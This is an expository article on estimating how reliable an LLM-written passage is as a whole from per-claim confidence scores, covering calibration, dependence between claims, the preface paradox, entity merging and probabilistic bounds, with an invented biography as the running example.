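# From confidence in single claims to confidence in a whole passage: dependence between claims in text written by language models

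## Claims, scores and three kinds of dependence

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t, each step uses p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), the probability of the next token given the prompt and everything written so far. When the model writes the last sentence of a biography, its input therefore includes the first sentence, whether or not that sentence is true.

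A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 pieces of information in an average ChatGPT biography, and 40% of its sentences combined correct and incorrect ones. Researchers who want to know how far to trust such a passage (one complete answer by a model) split it into claims, short statements that are each either true or false, and estimate how likely each one is to be true. A reader usually wants to know whether the whole passage contains an error, or how much of it is correct. How to work that out from the estimates for single claims depends on how the claims depend on one another.

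### From a passage to ten scores

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Tamsin Orrell, an invented botanist, and gets this:

> Tamsin Orrell was a botanist, born in Wales in 1871. She studied at the University of Edinburgh, where she took a doctorate in 1897. In 1903 she joined an expedition to Greenland and discovered a new species of moss there, which bears her name. She died in 1944, having lived into her seventies.

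Most methods for judging such a text split it into claims, score each claim, and then combine the scores. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe these three stages in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. After the first two stages, the Orrell biography might look like this, with invented scores:

| No. | Claim | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orrell was a botanist. | 0.95 |
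| 2 | Orrell was born in Wales. | 0.90 |
| 3 | Orrell was born in 1871. | 0.80 |
| 4 | Orrell studied at the University of Edinburgh. | 0.90 |
| 5 | Orrell took a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1897. | 0.70 |
| 6 | Orrell joined an expedition to Greenland in 1903. | 0.80 |
| 7 | Orrell discovered a new species of moss on the 1903 expedition. | 0.70 |
| 8 | The moss that Orrell discovered in 1903 bears her name. | 0.60 |
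| 9 | Orrell died in 1944. | 0.80 |
| 10 | Orrell lived into her seventies. | 0.85 |

A language model usually splits the passage into claims. The pipeline in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps each claim to fifteen words or fewer and replaces pronouns with names, so that a checker can understand it without the passage. There is no single correct way to split a passage. Claims 4 and 5 could be one claim, and claim 6 could be two. When Min and colleagues gave human annotators a machine-made list of claims to correct, the annotators split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

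*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) sorts nineteen scoring methods into four families. They use token probabilities, the model's internal activations, agreement among several answers to the same question, or the model's own verdict when asked whether its answer is right. To measure agreement, for example, a program asks the model for twenty more biographies of Orrell, finds that fourteen of them support claim 7, and gives that claim a score of 0.70. Token probabilities need only the original passage. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) locates the words that express a claim and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to those tokens. A false claim can score high on both measures, since a widespread misconception can appear in all twenty biographies with high token probabilities. *DECK* (2026), a classification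 of model errors, labels this case "entrenched".

The last stage combines the ten scores into one score for the passage. Bouchard and colleagues mainly use the average, while *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* uses either the average or the lowest score.

### What a good claim score is

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses p_i for the score of claim i and z_i for its label, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Ideally, p_i equals the claim's marginal probability, which is the probability that z_i = 1, averaged over the possible truth values of the other claims. The 0.70 for claim 7 is such an average. Once a reader learns that claim 6 is false, the probability of claim 7 drops to zero, because Orrell cannot have found a moss on an expedition she did not join.

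Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of claims with a score near 0.8 are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts claims into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between the average score and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

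A scorer can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 80% of all claims are true, a program that gives every claim 0.8 has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every score ruins a program's calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Calculating the probability that a passage is free of errors requires calibrated scores, whereas deleting the weakest claims requires only a good ranking. Current scorers are better at ranking than at calibration. Bouchard and colleagues tested scorers on biographies by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The best scorer for each model had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.80, but few scorers had a calibration error below 0.1. The ten Orrell scores are assumed to be calibrated, although most real scores are not.

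Dependence also complicates AUROC. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, distinguish pooled AUROC, which compares units from all answers, from within-answer AUROC, which compares only units in the same answer. A scorer can get a high pooled value by giving high scores to everything in easy answers and low scores to everything in hard ones, even if it cannot tell which units are wrong within any answer. On their tasks, such as multiplying large matrices, where a computer can calculate every correct entry, many models had within-answer values between 0.45 and 0.7 for the smallest units. These figures may not carry over to biographies, but someone reading about Orrell needs the within-answer kind.

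### Where the labels come from

Measuring calibration or AUROC requires knowing which claims are true. For biographies, the standard procedure comes from Min and colleagues. They took 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Annotators corrected the list of claims from each biography. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the material, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. The FActScore of a passage is the share of its claims marked Supported. The averages were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine.

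Annotators used the label Irrelevant partly for claims that rest on a false one. A biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed a television programme among her appearances. Wikipedia did not support the appearance, so annotators gave the label Irrelevant to the next claim, that the programme is a TV show, although nobody disputed it. Claim 8 in the Orrell biography would get the same label if claim 7 were false. Irrelevant claims also count against the passage, so one mistake can result in two or three claims that lower its score. The 58.3% for ChatGPT is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims with any of the three labels, and leaving out the irrelevant ones would raise it to about 65%.

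"Supported" also doesn't mean quite the same as "true". Min and colleagues searched the wider web for thirty unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three of them. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. The automated version of FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the claims. Their own checker, BAFE, which searches Google when Wikipedia has nothing, matched it on 89%. BAFE rated between 90% and 95% of GPT-4o's claims in biographies as true, while Bouchard and colleagues, using FActScore-style grading, got 79% for the same model. The difference in labelling probably explains a good part of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two groups also used different names and prompts.

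The choice of checker affects rankings of models less than it affects their absolute scores. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and reproduced the original ranking of ten models with a correlation above 0.99, but it gave GPT-4 a score of 50%, compared with 73% and 60% from the two original automated versions. Such differences hardly matter for ranking models, but they matter a good deal when a claim score is supposed to be a probability, because a score of 0.7 can be too high under one checker and too low under another.

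### Three relations that share a name

Researchers call claims "dependent" in at least three senses. All three probably apply to claims 6 and 7, which makes the senses easy to confuse, so it helps to find cases where only some of them apply.

*Statistical dependence* between two claims means that learning the label of one changes the probability of the other, so P(z_j = 1 | z_i = 0) differs from P(z_j = 1). Claims can have this kind of dependence alone, as when a user asks a model for Orrell's year of birth in one conversation and the date of her expedition in a fresh one. Neither answer is in the model's input when it writes the other, and a birth year gives no reason to believe that an expedition took place. But a wrong birth year suggests that the model has little reliable information about Orrell, which makes the expedition date more doubtful.

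The effect can be large. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of supported claims fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Suppose a collection of biographies is split evenly between these two groups, and claims are independent within each group. A claim drawn at random is then true with probability 0.48. If one claim in a biography is false, the subject is probably obscure, and the probability that another claim in the same biography is true drops to 0.28. That probability rises to 0.69 if the first claim is true. Someone who already knows how famous the subject is learns nothing about the second claim from the first. Fame is a shared cause here because it makes many claims true or false together, and this kind of dependence is always relative to what one already knows.

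*Causal influence* is a relation between pieces of text. One sentence influences a later one if removing or changing it changes what the model writes in the later one's place. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this by deleting a single sentence from a model's written reasoning and having the model write a later sentence again. They switched off random choice of tokens, so any change had to come from the deletion. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the model restated early in its reasoning that each sprint is 60 metres, then repeated this a few sentences later. Deleting the first statement did not change the later one, but deleting a filler sentence, in which the model announced that it would go step by step, made the model write something else. This is influence without the other two relations, because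 the filler has no truth value to correlate with anything and is not evidence about the length of a sprint.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use a looser measure of influence that also captures indirect effects. They have the model continue a text 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they keep the continuations that replace the sentence with something different in meaning, then compare how often a particular later sentence appears with and without the original. Both methods measure effects on what the model writes, but not whether it is true. Without claim 6, the model might have gone on to Orrell's teaching career instead of a moss, and the claims about teaching might have been just as reliable.

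*Logical support* is a relation between the contents of claims, in which one is a reason to believe the other. Claims 3 and 9 together prove claim 10, since anyone born in 1871 who died in 1944 lived to at least 72. Support does not depend on the order of writing, whereas influence runs only from earlier text to later text. If the biography had opened with Orrell's long life and given the dates at the end, the dates would still support the claim that he lived long.

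A case of support without statistical dependence is harder to construct, because a reason for a claim normally makes the claim more probable. The closest case is a conclusion that is almost certain even without the reason. Claim 9 gives 1944 as the year of Orrell's death, which entails that she was not alive in 2020. But a botanist who took a doctorate in 1897 had almost certainly died by 2020 anyway, so discovering that 1944 is wrong barely changes the probability. If the statement about 2020 is made in a separate conversation, there is no causal influence either.

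The three relations also call for different evidence. A careful reader can find logical support in the passage alone. Measuring statistical dependence requires many passages with labels. Establishing causal influence requires experiments on the model, and reading is a poor substitute. Levy and colleagues asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the texts were solutions to school mathematics problems, where one might expect the connections to be unusually clear. For this reason, studies of snowballing, in which an early false claim makes later ones more likely, have to distinguish correlation from influence. Zhao and colleagues and Amit and colleagues both first examined how errors cluster in finished text, then altered the early text and had the model continue from there.

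The ten scores for Tamsin Orrell show none of these relations. They average 0.80, the lowest is 0.60, and their product is about 0.10. Someone could report any of these three figures as the biography's reliability, and they would leave readers with very different impressions. What can we conclude about the whole passage from ten claim scores?

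## What a score for a whole passage can mean

The average, the lowest score and the product for the Orrell biography differ so widely because they estimate different things. A reader has to decide what the combined number should mean before choosing how to combine the scores.

A score for the biography could mean the expected share of its ten claims that are true. It could also mean the all-true probability, which is the probability that the biography contains no false claim. A more lenient alternative is the probability of more than k errors, where the user picks k. With k = 0, this is one minus the all-true probability. Finally, a score could measure whether the passage is true when read as a whole. A reader who has never heard of Orrell forms a picture of Orrell's life from the biography, and that picture can be wrong even if each claim is true by itself. It can also be roughly right when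 a claim is false, for instance if the biography dates Orrell's doctorate to 1897 and the correct year is 1898.

### Why dependence leaves the expected share alone

For a passage with n claims, labels z_i and marginal probabilities p_i, the expected share of true claims is

E[(z_1 + … + z_n) / n] = (p_1 + … + p_n) / n.

This follows from linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the claims are independent. For two claims, let a be the probability that both are true, b the probability that only claim 1 is true, and c the probability that only claim 2 is true. The expected number of true claims is 2a + b + c, which equals (a + b) + (a + c), or p_1 + p_2. It therefore depends only on the two marginal probabilities, not on how often the claims are true together.

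The all-true probability in this example is a, and the marginal probabilities do not determine it. Suppose each claim has a marginal probability of 0.9. Then a is 0.9 if the claims are always false together, and 0.8 if they are never false together, because one of them is then false 20% of the time. The expected share of true claims is 0.9 in both cases.

The expected share for the Orrell biography is therefore 0.80, even though claims 7 and 8 depend on claim 6. If the ten claims were independent, which they are not, the all-true probability would be the product of their scores, 0.10, and the probability of more than two errors would be 0.32. The lowest score, 0.60 for claim 8, is an upper limit on the all-true probability, because the ten claims cannot all be true more often than claim 8 is. It does not estimate any of these targets.

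### Two sets of passages with the same share

Suppose a model writes 100 passages of ten claims each, and 100 of the 1,000 claims are false. The errors could be spread evenly, one to a passage, or concentrated in 20 passages with five errors each, leaving the other 80 with none.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors packed together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims | 90% | 90% |
| Passages with no error | 0% | 80% |
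| Passages with more than one error | 0% | 20% |

Someone who needs passages without errors would prefer the errors packed into a few passages, while someone who can accept one error per passage would prefer them spread evenly. Claim scores may not distinguish the two cases, because a program that gives every claim a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on both sets.

If errors are spread evenly, a reader who finds the false claim knows that the other nine are true. If they are packed together, finding a false claim lowers the probability that each other claim in the passage is true from 0.90 to 0.56, since four of the remaining nine are false.

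In some real text, unsupported statements look packed into relatively few passages. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three AI tools gave to questions about documents, and 28 contained no unsupported statements. The faulty answers averaged 1.5 unsupported statements for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini, or about 31 in total. If those 31 had been spread across the 40 answers at random, only about 18 answers would have had none. The sample is small, and part of the packing comes from differences between the tools.

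Measured progress also depends on whether single claims or whole responses are scored. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compared that model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Single claims were 33% less likely to be false, but whole responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. This gap could arise if claims are independent. For example, if a response has 20 independent claims and each is false with probability 0.08, the response contains an error 81% of the time. Cutting the error rate per claim by a third reduces that to 67%, which is 18% less. The same gap could also arise if errors are packed into some responses, and GPT-5.4 makes fewer mistakes in those responses without making many of them error-free.

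### Which target suits which reader

Someone who looks up Orrell out of curiosity will probably remember one or two facts. If these are a random selection from the passage, the chance that each is true equals the share of the passage's claims that are true, so the score should be the expected share. That score is too optimistic if striking claims are both easier to remember and more often wrong.

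For a medical report, the all-true probability is the better target, because a doctor may act on any line and a single wrong dose can do harm. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on questions about pancreatic cancer, uses the percentage of responses with at least one factual error as its main measure of hallucination. The all-true probability counts a wrong dose and a wrong publication year as equally bad, so a hospital might reasonably apply it only to the claims that affect treatment.

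A checker's mistakes also matter more when whole answers are judged, because one false alarm is enough to fail an error-free answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another, it will fail 26% of error-free answers with 30 claims. *PanCanBench* guards against this by counting a claim as an error only if two models with web search, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both judge it incorrect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how common false alarms can be. Its system rewrites any claim that an automatic checker refutes, then checks the answer again. The checker refuted 76 claims in the final answers, but 27 of those came from statements that were originally correct. Of 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this count appears to include only errors that the checker caught, so the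 true figure could be higher.

A practical advantage of the all-true probability is that it doesn't depend on how a program splits the text into claims. In an answer with one true claim and one false claim, half the claims are true. If another program splits the true claim into three, the share of true claims rises to 75%, but the answer contains an error under both splits. The disadvantage is that longer answers have more chances to go wrong, so a model can raise its all-true probability by saying very little.

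An editor with time to check only one claim needs to know the probability that the passage contains more than one error. Correcting one claim can remove every error only if the passage has a single false claim and the editor happens to pick it. For the Orrell biography, the probability of more than one error would be 0.63 if the claims were independent, so a mistake would usually remain whichever claim the editor checked. One correction would more often be enough in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with their errors marked, where only 22.1% of the faulty answers contain more than one error.

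The editor also has to find the false claim, which requires a scorer that ranks claims well within a passage. Without one, checking a random claim finds the error one time in ten in a passage from the evenly spread set, and finds an error half the time in a faulty passage from the packed set. After finding an error in a packed passage, the editor can reject the whole passage.

### The preface paradox

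Trusting every claim in a passage while expecting it to contain an error may seem contradictory. Philosophers have discussed this problem since *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965), which described an author who believes each statement in a new book but also believes that at least one is false, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

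The author's position makes sense in terms of probability. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, considers a reasoner who draws over 1,000 conclusions that are each 99.9% probable. If 1,000 such conclusions are independent, the probability that at least one is false is 63%. The preface author doesn't need this calculation or its assumption of independence, because a record of errors in earlier books is direct evidence about whole books. Similarly, a collection of fully labelled passages is direct evidence about how often a model writes a passage without errors.

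The paradox arises for people who think in terms of belief and disbelief, and they have replied in several ways. Makinson held that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, with the "perhaps unwelcome" result that the author must change some belief to have a rational set. Others reject the principle that someone who rationally believes two things may also believe them together. Henry Kyburg rejected it in 1961 because of a similar puzzle about lotteries, and many philosophers joined him after Makinson's paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

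A game invented by Richard Foley, and retold in Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, supports Kyburg's side. Nine of ten cups cover a pea, and a player guesses whether each cup does, winning a dollar for each correct guess and losing a dollar for each wrong one. The best strategy is to guess "pea" for every cup, which earns eight dollars and guarantees one mistake. Each guess has a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the expected share of correct guesses is 0.9, but the probability that all ten are correct is zero. Clarke objects that if rational people may believe the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, we need an explanation of why valid arguments persuade anyone. On Clarke's account, the preface and the body of the book belong to different contexts, so the author's beliefs do not conflict.

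John Pollock's reply relies on dependence between statements. According to Doerpmund, Pollock held that confirming some statements in a book makes the others more likely, so the author may believe all of them. In a lottery with one winner, by contrast, each ticket found to have lost makes the remaining tickets more likely to win. Doerpmund answers with a lottery in which every hundredth draw has no winner. Learning that many tickets have lost then makes it more likely that nobody won, even though each losing ticket still makes the remaining ones more likely to win. Mutual support can also raise the probability that all the statements are true without making it high.

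Two further replies closely match the targets for a passage score. Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, discusses Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that an author who publishes a book asserts only that the vast majority of its statements are true. The matching target is the probability of more than k errors, for some small k. Cevolani prefers to say that the author offers the book as the best available approximation to the truth, knowing that it is probably false somewhere. Cevolani's measure of closeness to the truth adds one point for each true claim, subtracts φ points for each false one, and scales the total by a constant. Before scaling, adding a claim with probability p changes the expected total by p − φ(1 − p), which is positive if p is above φ/(φ + 1). If φ is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the Orrell biography would have a higher expected total without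 claims 5, 7 and 8. Dependence between claims does not change the expected total, because linearity of expectation applies here too. Unlike the share of true claims, this measure also rewards a passage for saying more.

Cevolani also considers the purely probabilistic reply, which drops talk of belief and keeps only the probabilities, but sees a drawback in it because people do believe things. The drawback is small for claim scores, since they are probabilities from the start.

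Sometimes the claims in a passage show that at least one of them must be false. Suppose a biography gives Orrell's birth as 1871, her death as 1944 and her age at death as 62. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three cannot be true, so the all-true probability is zero however high the scores are. Since at most two of the claims are true, their marginal probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Scores of 0.8 for each would add up to 2.4, which is too high. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that arbitrarily large sets of claims can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Checking claims one at a time or in pairs therefore cannot guarantee that a passage is consistent.

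### True claims in a false passage

A set of true claims is always consistent, but it can still mislead. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models merge people who share a name. When they asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. The biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, but it describes someone who never existed.

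Chiang and Lee proposed a corrected measure called D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. A program first splits the passage into claims, as for FActScore. It then sorts the claims into groups, putting two claims together if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person. For each group g, it finds the person e_g whose Wikipedia page matches the claims best, and it checks all claims in the group against that page alone. With n claims in total,

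D-FActScore = (1/n) × Σ_g Σ_{i in g} s(i, e_g),

where s(i, e_g) is 1 if the page about e_g supports claim i and 0 otherwise. All the claims about Dick Hanley fall into one group, so at least one of the two dates has to count as an error. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three people had a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

D-FActScore is still the share of claims that are supported, but whether a claim counts as supported now depends on the rest of the passage. "Hanley died in 1970" is true in a biography of the football figure and false in one of the swimmer, so a score computed from that sentence alone cannot be right in both cases.

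Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge people who share a name. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave each model five retrieved Wikipedia extracts, some of them about different people, and asked for a biography. The models were the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat, Vicuna-7b, Tulu-v2-13b-dpo and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Newer models have long since replaced all of them. Human annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models.

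| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |

The abstract reports a drop of over 10% for the open models, but only Llama-2-13b-chat had a drop that large. An automated version of the test, run on all five models and all 500 names, found drops of 1.5 to 8.6 points in its default setting. The automated version probably understates the problem, since it gave Llama-2-13b-chat 86.4% on the same biographies that annotators scored at 78.4%.

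The correction also changed the ranking. Llama-2-13b-chat scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore, because it copied accurate sentences from the extracts without separating the people they described. Its average output read like the biography of one person but drew on material about 1.7 people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account for each person.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models, so the table may describe only older ones. Later work suggests that the underlying difficulty persisted after those models, at least for a while. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tested automatic checking of single claims from biographies of people with shared names. The checker reached the right verdict, with evidence about the right person, for 77.5% of supported claims but only 22.4% of unsupported ones. Replacing pronouns with names, as many pipelines do, helps little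 when the name is ambiguous. *FactNet* (2026) asked models including GPT-4o short factual questions and found that 34% of the wrong answers confused related entities, such as those with similar names. It did not test long passages. Some software now tries to prevent the problem before writing starts. *mimeo* (2026), which collects an expert's public work, first searches the web to check whether several notable people share the expert's name.

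True claims can also mislead without shared names. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are correct, but the "because" is nonsense, and D-FActScore would not catch it. The order of events can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) used language models to rearrange true statements into false stories and tested whether existing evaluation methods could detect them. FActScore scored 50.45%, about the same as guessing, and a new method that also checks the order of events reached 65.25%.

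Omissions are harder still, because checking the claims in a passage doesn't reveal what is missing. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied which facts from news articles survive a discussion among several language models. It found that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when a good part of the content survives. If Edinburgh had later revoked Orrell's doctorate, the biography could leave this out and all ten claims would still be true.

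## How dependence changes the chance of an error-free passage

Dependence between claims does not change the expected share that are true, but it can greatly change the probability that all of them are true. For ten claims that are each true with probability 0.9, this probability is 0.349 if the claims are independent, but can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 if they are dependent. The most familiar forms of dependence arise when the model is less accurate on some subjects or when an early error leads to others. These make an error-free passage more likely than it would be if the claims were independent with the same marginal probabilities.

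### The product rule and the chain rule

Two claims are both true if the first is true and the second is true as well, so the probability is P(z_1 = 1) × P(z_2 = 1 | z_1 = 1). If the claims are independent, the condition makes no difference and the second factor is simply p_2. Repeating the argument for n independent claims gives the product rule:

all-true probability = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

Without independence, the conditions have to stay:

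all-true probability = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n, where q_k = P(z_k = 1 | z_1 = … = z_{k−1} = 1).

This is the chain rule, and it is exact for any kind of dependence. The factor q_k is the clean-prefix probability of claim k: among passages with no error before claim k, the proportion in which claim k is true. The other rule multiplies the marginal probabilities p_k instead, where p_k is the proportion of all passages in which claim k is true.

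In the Orrell biography, claim 8, that the moss discovered in 1903 bears Orrell's name, can be true only if claim 7 is, and claim 7 only if claim 6 is. All three are therefore true whenever claim 8 is, so the probability that all three are true is 0.60, while the product of their scores is 0.34. The chain rule gives the same 0.60 by multiplying 0.80 for claim 6, 0.70/0.80 for claim 7 given claim 6, and 0.60/0.70 for claim 8 given both. An Edinburgh doctorate (claim 5) also entails studying at Edinburgh (claim 4), and the dates in claims 3 and 9 entail claim 10. If the claims have no other dependence, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.23, more than twice the 0.10 from the product rule.

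Published arguments about long outputs multiply both kinds of probability. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes independent errors and calculates that a model with 99% accuracy per step completes 10 steps 90.4% of the time, 100 steps 36.6% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov (2025) disputes the same argument for tokens. Arbuzov argues that the correctness of a long output depends on a few decision points rather than on uniform accuracy per token, so reliability falls more slowly than exponentially, often as a power of the length.

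Multiplying clean-prefix probabilities, each the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct, gives the probability of an error-free sequence. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate for single moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, by testing models on a random selection of moves. For each move, the model gets the input it would have if every earlier move had been correct. Averaging over moves can still mislead, because a single move that the model always gets wrong would hardly change the average over a million moves but would make the probability of a perfect run zero.

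Conditional probabilities can also guarantee a minimum probability that a whole solution is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study a program that checks each step of a solution and retries the ones that fail. In one hypothetical example with 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99956 if everything before it is correct. The whole solution is then correct with probability above 0.956, even if the steps are not independent.

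### How far dependence can move the answer

Someone who knows the marginal probabilities but nothing about dependence can still limit the all-true probability:

max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ all-true probability ≤ the lowest p_i.

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is the lowest score among the claims, as in the Orrell biography. The lower bound depends on the expected number of errors, which is the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false. This sum is at least as large as the probability that some claim is false, because a passage with three errors counts three times toward it. The lower bound is therefore one minus the expected number of errors, or zero if that number is above one.

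If ten claims each have a 0.9 chance of being correct, the expected number of errors is one, so the bounds on the chance of an error-free passage are 0 and 0.9. The lower bound is reached if every passage has one error, and the upper bound if a tenth of the passages are wrong in every claim and the rest in none. For the Orrell biography the bounds are 0 and 0.60, which is nearly useless to a reader.

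The bounds become informative when errors are rare. With ten claims that each have a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all are true lies between 0.90 and 0.99. The product rule gives 0.904, close to the lower bound, because independent errors this rare seldom occur in the same passage. Dependence could lower that figure by less than half a percentage point but raise it by more than eight. Longer passages need more reliable claims for the same guarantee. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 that all 35 claims in a biography are true, whatever the dependence between them, the claims' average probability of being true must be about 0.997.

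### A shared cause

In the earlier even mixture of famous and obscure people, based on Min and colleagues' figures, 80% of claims about famous people and 16% of claims about obscure people are true, so the marginal probability is 0.48. For biographies of ten claims, the product rule gives an all-true probability of 0.0006. The correct figure is the average of 0.8^10 and 0.16^10, which is 0.054, more than eighty times as high. Nearly all the flawless biographies are about famous people, and the product rule underestimates how many there are because it uses the average probability of 0.48 for every claim.

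The beta-binomial model extends this to a continuous range of subjects. Each passage has its own accuracy θ, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Given θ, each claim is true with probability θ, independently of the others. The marginal probability is p = α/(α + β), and any two claims in the same passage have correlation c = 1/(α + β + 1). If p is 0.9 and c is 0.2, then α is 3.6 and β is 0.4. About 53% of passages then have an accuracy above 0.95, and about 9% have one below 0.7.

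The clean-prefix probability of claim k in this model is

q_k = (α + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1),

which starts at 0.90, rises to 0.92 for the second claim and reaches 0.969 for the tenth. Each true claim is evidence that the model knows the subject, so the next claim becomes more credible. Multiplying the ten values gives 0.573, compared with 0.349 for independent claims. The improvement grows with length. For 100 claims the product rule gives 0.00003 and the beta-binomial model 0.25, because the model's all-true probability falls roughly as a power of the length.

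The same correlation makes the share of true claims less predictable. The variance of this share is p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)c), where the last factor, called the design effect, is 2.8 here. The standard deviation rises from 0.095 to 0.159, and the probability of more than three errors in a passage rises from 0.013 to 0.086. Because of the design effect, ten claims from one passage provide about as much information about a model's general accuracy as 3.6 independent claims. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) similarly warns against treating 2,000 dependent responses as 2,000 independent trials.

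In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the beta-binomial model to repeated attempts at the same problem. According to a formula based on the design effect, 32 attempts at problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, provided 96% to 98% of the information about the correct answer that unlimited attempts could provide. That implies correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between attempts. Attempts at one problem presumably have more in common than different claims about one person, so these figures do not show that a correlation of 0.2 is realistic for a biography.

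The mean and correlation do not determine the all-true probability. Suppose nine in ten passages have an accuracy of 0.945 and the rest have 0.50. The mean is again 0.9 and the correlation 0.2, but the all-true probability is 0.51. If instead 64% of passages have an accuracy of 1 and the rest have 0.72, the mean and correlation stay the same and the all-true probability rises to 0.66. It depends mostly on how many passages have an accuracy very close to 1, which is hard to infer from the correlation between pairs of claims. However, a shared cause that affects all claims equally cannot lower the all-true probability below p^n, because the average of θ^n is never lower than the nth power of the average θ.

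In the beta-binomial model, the clean-prefix probability rises even though the error rate within each passage stays constant. The chance of a first error at the next claim falls from 10% to 3% over ten claims because passages with high error rates tend to have an error early and drop out of the count. The fall doesn't mean that the language model becomes more careful as it writes.

The same problem arises in research on how long AI agents can work without failing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of task length fitted the data well. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Other analyses fitted the survival curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means constant risk and a lower κ means declining risk, and estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. *Within-task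 hazards of AI agents* argues that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish a risk that declines within each task from differences between tasks.

### Dependence between neighbours only

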